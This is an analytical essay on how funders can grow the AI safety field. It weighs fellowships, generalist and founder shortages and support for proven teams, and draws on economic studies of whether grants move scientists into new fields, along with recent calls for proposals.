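Fellowships may therefore produce more of the same kinds of research that already exist. One critic of Kidd's essay argued that people overestimate multipliers because recruits tend to drift from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter. The critic claimed that MATS had dropped almost all its mentors who worked on the hard part of alignment.

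Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, and that the decision drew on feedback from past fellows and advice from a committee that included experts in the mentors' field. The critic then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but didn't accept a committee's advice as an excuse. If most experts are wrong about which problems matter, a committee of experts will probably repeat the mistake.

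MATS does try to keep some variety in its research when it chooses mentors. It distinguishes "Connectors", who develop new research directions, from "Iterators", who make progress on existing ones through experiments. Kidd says that the proportion of strong Connectors seems to have fallen, but that their number has generally risen because the programme has grown. This is reassuring if the field needs a certain number of original thinkers, but less so if those thinkers need to find each other or if newcomers learn what counts as good work from the majority.

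Tighter selection could also remove unusually good people along with bad ones. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS remembered more very incompetent people in the earlier round, but also more deeply impressive ones. This is only one person's memory, but a programme that selects on coding tests and research experience might well have this effect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that the quality of the typical MATS fellow has been declining for several rounds. Kidd says that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements have all improved. They may both be right, because Kidd is measuring technical ability and Habryka cares more about whether fellows understand why AI might cause extinction. Habryka also expects that as the field attracts more people who want its money and jobs, they will learn to look like what selectors want. Kidd noticed little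 pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, but this doesn't fully answer Habryka's concern, because applicants who successfully imitated good ones would be accepted and have no reason to complain.

Kidd, a leading advocate of training, believes that research areas such as AI control and interpretability can usefully absorb many more people. But if new ideas are the main shortage, he says, a "hits-based approach" is ideal, and funders should pay for contests, prizes for ideas and programmes that help people develop new research agendas. Whether a funder needs to spend speculatively on new ideas now depends on how good the existing research areas are, because if they all share a mistaken assumption, newly trained fellows will share it too.

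### The shortage of generalists and founders

Fellowships mostly train researchers, but the field may have a greater shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) makes this case while announcing a new programme from Constellation and the field-building organisation Kairos. Research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may get hundreds of applications but often only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements.

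These figures affect the multiplier. If 30 qualified people want one research job, a thirty-first adds little unless they are much better than the rest. A good programme manager, though, may fill a post that would have stayed empty. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few qualified people applied when IAPS looked for someone to help run its policy fellowship.

Grantmakers are a similar case. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Much of that money would otherwise go unspent.

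Founders could relieve the shortage of research jobs as well. Kidd reports that mentor applications to MATS are growing by 50 percent a year and fellow applications even faster, while the number of working researchers is growing by only 25 percent. At those rates, mentor applications would be five times as high in four years, and the number of working researchers 2.4 times as high. He concludes that the field mainly lacks training programmes and founders. Because employers are already scarce, the case for founders is stronger. Another commenter on his essay warned that a founder adds little by starting a fifth evaluations company and should look for a neglected problem instead.

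Most of these claims come from organisations that train or hire generalists, and those organisations name few of the employers they spoke to. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), a small independent project, supports the claims only in part. It draws on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people at field-building and governance organisations. Among respondents, personal referrals were the most common way to hire. One small research organisation no longer considered hiring a major challenge after a single referral solved its problem.

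Several interviewees said the field has plenty of motivated junior people but lacks senior people with years of experience in management, policy or communications. They thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One reader who had run an AI safety group doubted this, because people in the field see its strategic questions so differently that a short summary can't cover them adequately. Another reader, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of a shortage, since many experienced professionals at the bootcamp were already looking for such work. Part of the problem may be that employers and candidates don't know each other.

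If senior people are scarce, funders should recruit from other professions. Kairos and Constellation think junior people can learn the work quickly if someone lets them try, and designed their Generator Residency to give them that chance. They planned to take 15 to 30 people for three months in summer 2026. They select the people first, as a fellowship does, and provide mentors and office space. The residents then propose their own projects and get a budget to carry them out, much as they would with a speculative grant.

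## The case for funding proven work first

Training programmes and speculative grants both spend money on people who may turn out to be good at AI safety. A funder can instead start with people who have already shown they are good at it, and spend what is left on growing the field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI and has evaluated applications for SFF in four rounds, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave low priority to talent development and other indirect work. He saw plenty of good direct work that needed money, and he expected other evaluators to favour talent development anyway. The second reason would not apply if all evaluators shared his priorities.

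Mowshowitz also gives the counterargument. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be able to sell shares and give away a lot of money, so the field will need more people and projects to spend it on. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives this as a main reason for starting the fund. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. Organisations take time to build, so if funders wait for this money before they support new ones, there will be too few organisations to spend it well.

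In July 2026, though, Mowshowitz still saw more good work than SFF could pay for. He reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more money and much better opportunities than before. Over 200 applications remained after a first filter, and he would happily have given his choices far more money than the round had.

### Gaps left by the largest funder

Good organisations can lack money for reasons unrelated to their quality. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described several such cases in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), after evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether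 AI systems could be conscious, outreach to high-school students, and the community around LessWrong. Todd thought it also gave too little to technical safety organisations, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess them.

Todd guessed that many of these groups could get money from only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. He estimated that their *funding bar*, the least good per dollar that a funder will accept, was 1.5 to 3 times higher than that of other applicants in the SFF round. If the bar is twice as high for one kind of work, funders will reject some projects of that kind that would do nearly twice as much good per dollar as projects they accept elsewhere.

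Some of the groups that needed money had strong records. SFF gave Apollo $250,000, but Apollo's budget was in the millions. METR had received nothing from Open Philanthropy recently, and its computing costs were growing very fast. SFF allocated over $19 million in that round, more than the $5–15 million it had planned, and Todd still saw funding gaps.

Todd's list also includes some efforts to grow the field, such as MATS, the Tarbell Fellowship and a high-school programme called Non-trivial. He expected each additional fellow to add less than the last but still thought more fellowships were a reasonable use of money. He also thought new donors would probably fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. Some of those gaps may have closed since then, as Moskovitz himself is contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

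### Concentrated output and scarce mentors

Existing researchers have a strong claim to the money if a few of them produce most of the value. Suppose the field has 1,000 people and the person ranked k contributes 1/k as much as the best one, so the tenth-best contributes a tenth as much. The top 10 people then produce 39 percent of the total, and the top 100 produce 69 percent. If another 1,000 people join and all rank below the first 1,000, total output rises by only 9 percent. A funder could achieve the same gain by making the top 10 people about a quarter more productive.

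But if the newcomers are as able as the people already in the field, some of them will rank near the top, and doubling the number of people will roughly double the output. Marius Hobbhahn made a similar point in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after he founded Apollo. The field then had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time workers, and he saw no reason to think they included all of the most valuable people. He added that the best people are hard to identify in advance and can achieve more with a team around them.

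The supply of mentors also limits how quickly the field can usefully grow. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, once considered what fraction of people LTFF should fund. He thought it should fund most people who could get into a machine-learning doctorate at any university, and a similar number of others, such as strong programmers, if they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentors. Mentors have useful ideas that less experienced people can help develop. But mentors are scarce and choose the strongest candidates, and Shah didn't think the weaker ones were worth funding without a mentor.

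If 100 mentors can each supervise three people well, a funder who pays for 500 newcomers will leave 200 of them without good supervision. The funder might do better to pay for an assistant or an operations manager, so that an experienced researcher has time to supervise a fourth person. Shah hoped that newcomers could eventually learn enough from written material to do useful research alone.

Hobbhahn agrees that mentors are scarce, but he thinks many fairly junior people could supervise others, especially if they have managed people elsewhere. He also says many capable mentors work at large AI companies, where they have good pay and colleagues but little reason to take on lots of newcomers. New organisations would give more people the chance to learn to mentor. This seems right over several years, but a new organisation needs experienced people at the start, and it may have to take them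 from existing teams.

### The cost of uncertain funding

Even successful teams have to spend time raising money. Mowshowitz thinks this is especially hard on the creative people who do much of the best work. They have to plan around the next application and choose projects that others will easily understand. He can write full-time because anonymous donors support him with essentially no conditions, and he recommends similar grants for others who have earned a funder's trust.

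Uncertain funding can also drive newcomers away from an established team. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied American biomedical labs whose main grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were due for renewal. NIH eventually renewed every grant, but the money arrived more than 30 days late for over a fifth of them. The study used tax and earnings records to compare the careers of people in the labs with late funding with those of people in similar labs that had no gap.

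In labs with only one such grant, a gap raised the chance that someone no longer worked in the US by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. It was about twice as large for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, while the researchers found no effect on faculty employment. About half of the people who left US employment because of a gap seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. One lab head said a technician had already moved to a new job by the time the money came.

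The effect did not appear in labs with more than one of these grants, presumably because they could use the other money to pay people during a gap. This supports giving good teams a reserve or a longer grant, even if their work would continue without it. The size of the effect may differ in AI safety, where junior staff often have other well-paid options and might leave sooner.

### Adverse selection and the funding bar

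A funder who supports only what others have rejected faces *adverse selection*, which means its applications are worse than average because better-informed funders have already funded many of the good ones. Suppose 20 of 100 projects that apply for money are good. The first funder judges 80 percent of projects correctly, so it accepts 16 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 poor ones. A second, equally accurate funder then judges the remaining projects independently.

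| Group of projects | Good | Poor | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Accepted by the first funder | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Left over | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Accepted by the second funder | 3.2 | 12.8 | 20% |

Half of the first funder's grants go to good projects, but only a fifth of the second funder's do. To match the first funder's success rate, the second would need to judge about 94 percent of projects correctly. The second funder does even worse if both rely on the same references and make the same mistakes.

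This is a problem for anyone who funds newcomers because others won't, and also for donors who want to support established teams, since other funders have probably already paid for the most obvious ones. Mowshowitz therefore advises donors to use local knowledge. A project's lack of funding isn't evidence against it if donors know that other funders never heard of it, or that a funder turned down that whole category of work as a matter of policy, as in some of Todd's examples.

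Fear of adverse selection can also make funders too cautious. Mowshowitz expects many new donors to give through organisations that worry about it, choose safe projects and make the same mistakes. This would leave good opportunities for donors who are willing to consider unusual projects and can tell which ones are good.

A funder should set its bar according to the best other use of the money, such as a different project, another funder's grants or something it could fund later. LTFF raised its bar in late 2022, when less money was available. By its own ratings, the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. In 2023 it also put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that still met the bar.

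One LTFF manager compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. An application that cost five times as much had to do more good than five such grants. Shah adds in a comment that the decision can depend on the applicant's circumstances, because someone may be worth funding only if they have a mentor.

A fund with a spending deadline may be tempted to accept worse projects. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose how to hand over its remaining money partly to avoid lowering the bar significantly. They also argued that the difficulty of noticing important, underrated ideas is a bigger obstacle to spending billions of dollars well than a shortage of evaluators' time, and that full-time grantmakers rarely have the deep knowledge needed to notice them. In the example above, a second funder would benefit from someone who knows why one of the four good projects is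 good, but would gain little from hiring more people who judge projects as the first funder does.

### Rewarding past work

Mowshowitz wants retroactive funding to become a tradition, so that people who make big contributions can expect a reward afterwards. He gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up what seemed to be most of his net worth to keep his right to speak publicly about OpenAI when he left the company. Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast that the US Vice President read.

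A reward can't change what someone has already done, so a funder who thinks only about what the next dollar will achieve has no reason to pay it. But if people expect funders to think this way, they won't do the work in the hope of a reward. Suppose a year of independent work would cost someone $60,000 in lost pay. A 30 percent chance of earning a $200,000 reward would cover this on average. If they think the funder has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, the reward has to be $400,000.

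Mowshowitz has a similar objection to donors who act as a *funder of last resort*, paying for something only when it would otherwise collapse. Suppose two organisations can each afford one of their two projects. The first pays for its best project and asks donors to fund the other. The second pays for its weaker project and tells donors that its best one will have to close without their money. Donors who always want to rescue the most valuable work will support the second organisation, which teaches the first to put its best work at risk. This approach also penalises organisations that keep their costs low.

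Funders should still give some weight to what would happen without their grant. Mowshowitz has high confidence in the AI Futures Project but says it doesn't currently need money. One LTFF manager thought a workshop grant was only about a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been, partly because the organisation might have run the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would free up its own money for something less valuable. A sensible compromise is to give trusted teams enough money to plan ahead without proving their worth every year, but to stop when they have more than they can use.

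Dependable rewards for good work also give people a reason to enter the field. Someone considering a career in AI safety may care less about a six-month grant than about what happens to good researchers after five years. If reliable funding raised a newcomer's chance of a ten-year career by ten percentage points, it would add a year of paid work on average, twice as much as the grant. It would be worth most to people who expect to be good at the job, who are also the people funders want to attract. Tham and colleagues suggest that funding delays may discourage people from becoming scientists, although they didn't test this.

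Reliable funding for existing work can therefore attract newcomers too, though it does less for someone who can't afford the first six months.

### Paying established people to take risks

Funders can support speculative work by experienced researchers as well as newcomers. They can give experienced researchers enough time and freedom to try something that may fail, as Coefficient Giving did with Geoffrey Irving's new organisation. There is evidence from biology that this can work.

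*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones funded by NIH. The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, required specific results and were hard to renew after a project failed.

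Howard Hughes chooses its investigators carefully, so a simple comparison with NIH scientists would partly reflect differences in talent. The researchers gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's work changed over time, which removes any constant difference in ability. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and changes in their research suggested they were exploring new topics. MIT News reported that they wrote about twice as many highly influential papers as some of their peers. Pierre Azoulay said that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

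This was not a randomised experiment, and Howard Hughes may have noticed promise that the data didn't capture. Its investigators also got several benefits together, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. Howard Hughes has since extended its grants from five years to seven because it believes that stable support encourages risk-taking. But as *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) notes, economic models of long-term incentives also include the risk that people will work less hard.

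The same approach may be harder to apply in AI safety. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could choose from many biologists with long records, while few people have worked on AI safety for even ten years. Funders may also struggle to tell whether a researcher's project is slow because it is ambitious or because it is failing.

### Can growth do harm?

Some people think that adding newcomers can make the field worse. They worry that standards will fall, which matters a lot only if good work is hard to find. In that case, if the share of papers worth reading falls from a half to a fifth, someone who reads 50 papers a year will find 10 good ones instead of 25. Coordination also becomes harder, since a field of 400 people has about 80,000 possible pairs of colleagues and a field of 1,100 has about 600,000. Growth is hard to reverse, because people who earn a living from a line of research will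 resist ending it.

One defender of growth replied that even very inefficient fields, such as medicine, progress faster when more people join. Nobody has to speak to all 1,100 colleagues, and organisations can handle much of the coordination. But a small field with few agreed standards may be less able than medicine to absorb many people at once.

Newcomers may also take what they learn to AI companies and help make AI more capable. Hobbhahn thinks some will do this because they can't find a job in AI safety, and he uses it as an argument for creating more organisations. It is also an argument against training people faster than the field can employ them.

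John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, believes most of the field has already crowded into easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to find out what an AI system knows, even if something has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on making AI systems debate each other. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on anything crucial, but Bob's results are much easier to see than his effect on humanity's chances.

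Suppose newcomers are split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 60 percent of those on easy problems and 10 percent of those on hard ones produce enough to get another grant. After one year, only 14 percent of the people who remain work on hard problems. After two years, fewer than 3 percent do.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through student groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. He thinks most of these students lack the ability and technical knowledge to make progress on the hardest problems. When they run into one, they switch to something easier and find a reason why it is useful. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

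If he is right, funding proven work first has a similar problem. People build a track record by producing visible results, so a funder who rewards track records will keep paying Bob. The argument supports recruiting different people and giving them several years to work on a hard problem.

Many people disagree with Wentworth's picture of the field. One reviewer wrote that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he dismisses is a sensible choice of problems people can solve. The reviewer also repeated another commenter's point that most work in many fields is poor but a few people still do good work. Another critic compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were learning only superficial patterns while the networks kept improving. A more favourable reviewer found his account of recruitment insightful but thought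 people could also do great work by following their curiosity.

Hobbhahn's main reply to people who doubt that the field should grow is that organisations are already turning away people who could do the work. In 2023 he thought Apollo's applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that for every job there were about two people who could contribute within a month, and perhaps 20 who could contribute given half a year and decent mentorship. He had no solid method for this estimate and admitted that he was biased because he had just founded an organisation.

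He suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person to do research for about a year. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he thought little would be lost, because many of the people involved would otherwise have been unable to work on AI safety. But the loss would also include whatever else the money could have funded. At the top of that range, a group of five would cost $1.5 million, more than METR would have received if SFF had distributed an extra $15 million in 2025.

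## Does grant money cause people to change field?

Speculative grants to newcomers, like Hobbhahn's plan for new organisations, assume that money can bring in people who would otherwise work on something else. The best test of this comes from American biologists, who change topic for money, but only slightly and for large sums. AI safety funders have attracted many applications from outsiders but have published little about how many of those applicants changed field.

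### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health mostly lets biologists choose what to propose, but it also issues targeted calls that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Staff use these calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Thomas Insel, when he directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said they could "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". An AI safety funder who invites proposals from outsiders has much the same aim.

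In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) investigated whether people who won these grants did research they wouldn't otherwise have done. He couldn't just compare winners with losers, because the winners probably had better proposals. Reviewers score each proposal, but the score needed to win depends on the budget of the relevant NIH institute, so two equally good proposals can have different chances. Myers used this to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. His data covered almost 5,000 applications to targeted calls and over 29,000 to open competitions.

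Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, so the money changed what people studied. But Myers reports in an article for the London School of Economics that both effects faded after four to five years, about as long as a large NIH grant lasts. A call can therefore fill a gap for a few years without producing many *lasting net entrants* for a funder who wants them, meaning people who came because of the money, weren't drawn from other work in the same field, and stayed.

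Myers also estimated how much money it takes to make someone apply for a grant on an unfamiliar topic. About 140,000 scientists could have answered each call, which gave him over 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, the chance that the scientist in a pair applied was about 1 in 1,800. To measure how closely each call resembled the scientist's earlier papers, he used an algorithm designed to find related articles. It gives two documents a high score if both mention the same rare topics many times.

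He then modelled the value of applying, V, as

V = F(s) + G(p) + δn + other features of the call and the scientist.

Here, s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money on offer, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. More rivals make applying less attractive, so δ is negative. If scientists are more willing to apply for unfamiliar topics when p is high, the model shows how much money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

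The model has to include rival applicants because a call that offers more money attracts more of them, which hides part of the money's appeal. In one version, a standard deviation more money (a typical amount of variation between calls) raised the chance of applying by 2.4 per 10,000 when Myers ignored rivals and by 4.1 per 10,000 when he included them. A standard deviation more similarity raised the chance by 17.5 per 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

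Even a change of topic that most outsiders would consider small took much more funding. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. These two projects are one standard deviation apart on Myers's scale. He estimates that the virologist would need four times as much expected funding to be equally happy with the less similar one.

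In an article for the London School of Economics, Myers estimates that it takes roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change direction by 30 percent, a shift that is common in his data. None of NIH's common types of grant pays that much. The $4 million is also an expected amount, so a scientist with a 50 percent chance of winning would need to be competing for $8 million. The figure is best treated as a rough guide, because the article predates the published paper, and in that paper's abstract Myers writes only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding".

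Despite the high price of getting people to change field, calls worth $2–3 million in total drew applicants, probably because most of them already worked close to the topic and had little to change. Similarly, an AI safety funder should expect many of the first applicants to be people who can describe what they already do as safety research.

Targeted calls may still be worth their cost. In a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same. The published paper is more favourable, concluding that targeted research may more than make up for its extra cost because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Applicants to both kinds of competition had published about 17 papers as first or last author beforehand, but applicants to targeted calls published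 slightly more afterwards, 10.3 papers compared with 9.0.

A funder can get good work from a targeted call without attracting many beginners. About 20 percent of applicants to NIH's targeted calls were "new investigators", its term for people who haven't yet won a major NIH grant, compared with 26 percent in its open competitions.

Outsiders also stay away for reasons other than money. Myers cites research on fields that lost a scientist to an untimely death. Although nobody paid them more, people from neighbouring fields then moved in, perhaps because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. An AI safety funder might get a similar effect from mentors who welcome outsiders or from a clear list of open problems.

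Myers finds it surprising that major science funders offer almost no support for changing fields. They expect their money to produce papers, but a scientist who wants to switch first needs time to learn. The Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* proposes "field-shift" grants to help established scientists start work in an entirely new area. LTFF's grants for a few months of study were a small version of this idea, mostly for people much earlier in their careers.

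### Keeping people who might leave

Small grants can have large effects when people have few other sources of money. Shortly after the Soviet Union broke up, when public funding for science there had collapsed, the financier George Soros funded grants to over 28,000 scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studied the grants' effects. Because a formula determined eligibility, the study could compare scientists who only just qualified with those who only just missed out. The two groups should have been much alike apart from the grant.

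Near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled the number of papers people published. They also made scientists significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted a long time. By contrast, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication. One likely reason for the difference is that American scientists who are turned down for one grant can often get another, while most Soviet scientists had nowhere else to apply.

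The people in Ganguli's study were already scientists, and the grants let them continue. The scientists in Myers's study faced a harder change, since they had to give up a topic they knew and liked. The two results are consistent, but they don't prove that keeping people is generally cheaper than moving them, because the countries and circumstances were so different. They do support the argument for reliable funding, as does Tham and colleagues' research on late NIH grants. A junior researcher whose money is about to run out may be the easiest person for a funder to influence.

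### How far this applies to AI safety

Biologists are probably harder to move into a new field than most people who might enter AI safety. The applicants Myers studied had won their first major NIH grant about eight years earlier on average. They had laboratories, and a single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. A recent graduate in computer science has much less to give up. A machine-learning engineer who moves into interpretability keeps most of their skills and tools, while someone who comes from tort law or pure mathematics has more to learn. The grant money needed to get someone to switch may therefore vary a lot within AI safety.

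Also, most of an NIH grant goes on research costs such as staff and equipment, while a personal grant in AI safety mainly covers living expenses. So the $4 million figure doesn't mean that each new AI safety researcher would cost that much.

Many people also enter the field because they think the work is morally important, and they may accept less money than they could earn elsewhere rather than demand extra to switch. LTFF's managers relied on this. Their rule of thumb for new, unproven grantees, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations*, was to offer roughly 70 percent of what the person would earn in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 would therefore get about $105,000 and give up about $45,000 a year to work on safety.

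This doesn't show that grants are good at attracting people, because those who accepted such offers had already chosen to apply and were probably the keenest. A moral motive makes a small grant more likely to be enough, but it also makes it more likely that the person would have entered the field without one.

Other differences make it harder to draw people into AI safety with grants. A strong machine-learning researcher can earn far more at an AI company than a biologist can usually earn outside biology, whereas the Soviet scientists had lost their normal funding. A small grant might persuade a student to spend a summer on safety research, but it won't do much to attract someone with an offer from a frontier laboratory. The economic studies give funders good reasons to ask whether people stay in the field and whether they really change what they work on, but they can't show how much money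 it would take to draw researchers into AI safety.

### Four calls for proposals

AI safety funders have tried to attract outsiders with several large calls for proposals. The Future of Life Institute ran the first in 2015, after a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk gave $10 million, of which the institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) announced that about 300 applicants had asked for about $100 million in total, despite the short notice and unusual topic. He invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals.

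Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funder added $1,186,000 to the institute's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought the call was the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also worried that good applicants might lose interest in the subject if they were rejected, so it wanted the process to go well for them too. The institute funded 37 projects, and its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million.

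Some of the money went to people already in the field, such as Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other recipients were established computer scientists, such as Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, who worked on detecting anomalies. Neither Tegmark nor Open Philanthropy says what share of the applicants was new to AI safety. That share would be hard to determine, because research on explanations or anomalies can be both ordinary computer science and safety work.

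The call also shows that a grant can be too small to attract the people a funder wants. Reviewers advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and the rules limited overheads, the share a university keeps for general costs, to 15 percent. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the money didn't justify the effort. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems. These applicants, like Myers's biologists, had plenty of other things to work on.

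It is also hard to separate the effect of the grants from the effects of the conference and open letter that preceded them. In *2015 a year in review*, the Future of Life Institute claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that almost everyone there had signed an open letter about it by the end. Thousands of others signed later. A computer scientist who became interested in 2015 might have been responding to the letter, to respected colleagues who signed it or to the grants. Open Philanthropy reviewed the grant a year and a half after the projects began, and wrote that the grant's success was somewhat difficult to assess because the main aim was to develop the field.

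OpenAI was more explicit about wanting newcomers. In December 2023, it and Eric Schmidt launched the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on keeping AI systems safe once they become much more capable than people. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time.

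OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, and it asked recipients only for a short email every quarter and public results at the end. These terms make it easier for a researcher to try the field, but they also make it easy to take the money for one project and then leave. OpenAI didn't say how it would find out who stayed, and there seems to be no public count of how many recipients were new to alignment.

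The funder's commitment may affect that too. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI later dissolved its superalignment team. The company has since started a safety fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. But a graduate student who changed topic in 2024, partly because a leading company seemed to want this research, might reasonably have had second thoughts.

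In 2025 Open Philanthropy published a *Request for Proposals* covering 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. It welcomed both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and grants could range from $50,000 for computing to $5 million for a new organisation. Open Philanthropy called the request "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for funding.

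That design is good for finding demand, but it is a poor measure of willingness to change field because Open Philanthropy told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Someone could ask for money to start a university laboratory while still considering a job in industry. Thousands of such replies would show that people were curious and perhaps wanted funding, but not that they would change field.

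Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million. New partners, including OpenAI with about £5.6 million, have raised the total to £27 million, which also has to pay for later rounds. OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence which projects win.

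| Call | Money | Applications | Projects funded | Share new to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $6.5M | about 300 | 37 | not reported |
| OpenAI, 2023 | $10M | not in its announcement | not in its announcement | no public count found |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | about $40M planned | not in the call | not in the call | not in the call |
| UK AISI, first round | £27M available, including later rounds | over 800 | 60 | not reported |

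The Alignment Project shows that a call for proposals can bring people into AI safety while letting them use the expertise they already have. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, both prominent economists, will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein at Stanford helped develop a method for training AI systems more predictably and will now test it at a larger scale. LawZero also received a grant, but it is a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI, so its staff already worked on the problem.

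Myers's results suggest that applying familiar tools to a new problem is the cheapest kind of change, and that economists who do this lose less than those who retrain as machine-learning engineers. The risk is that applicants will only relabel their existing work. A funder could check for this with a method like Myers's, by comparing proposals with applicants' earlier papers. It could also look at their papers five years later to see whether they still work on alignment.

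The number of applications may also overstate how many capable people want to enter the field. A funder who asked for proposals on corrigibility, the problem of making AI systems let people correct them or switch them off, received over 100 applications by email, for amounts between $1,000 and $300,000. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* says that about 75 percent didn't look promising. Corrigibility is a narrow subject and that was one person's judgement, but it is a reason not to count 800 applications as 800 potential researchers.

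Funders could learn a great deal from what people do after narrowly missing a grant. UK AISI shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund in the first round, and the Future of Life Institute turned down roughly as many after inviting full proposals. If most of these applicants did the safety research anyway, the grants changed less than they seemed to. If nearly all of them went back to their old topics while the winners stayed, the money probably mattered. The winners had better proposals on average, so a fair comparison would focus on applicants near the cut-off, as Ganguli did.

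### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving has studied the question by asking people in the field how they got there. Its capacity-building team ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023, each with a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. In one open-ended question, the team asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers, which could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

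*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 percent of the 329 respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
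| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
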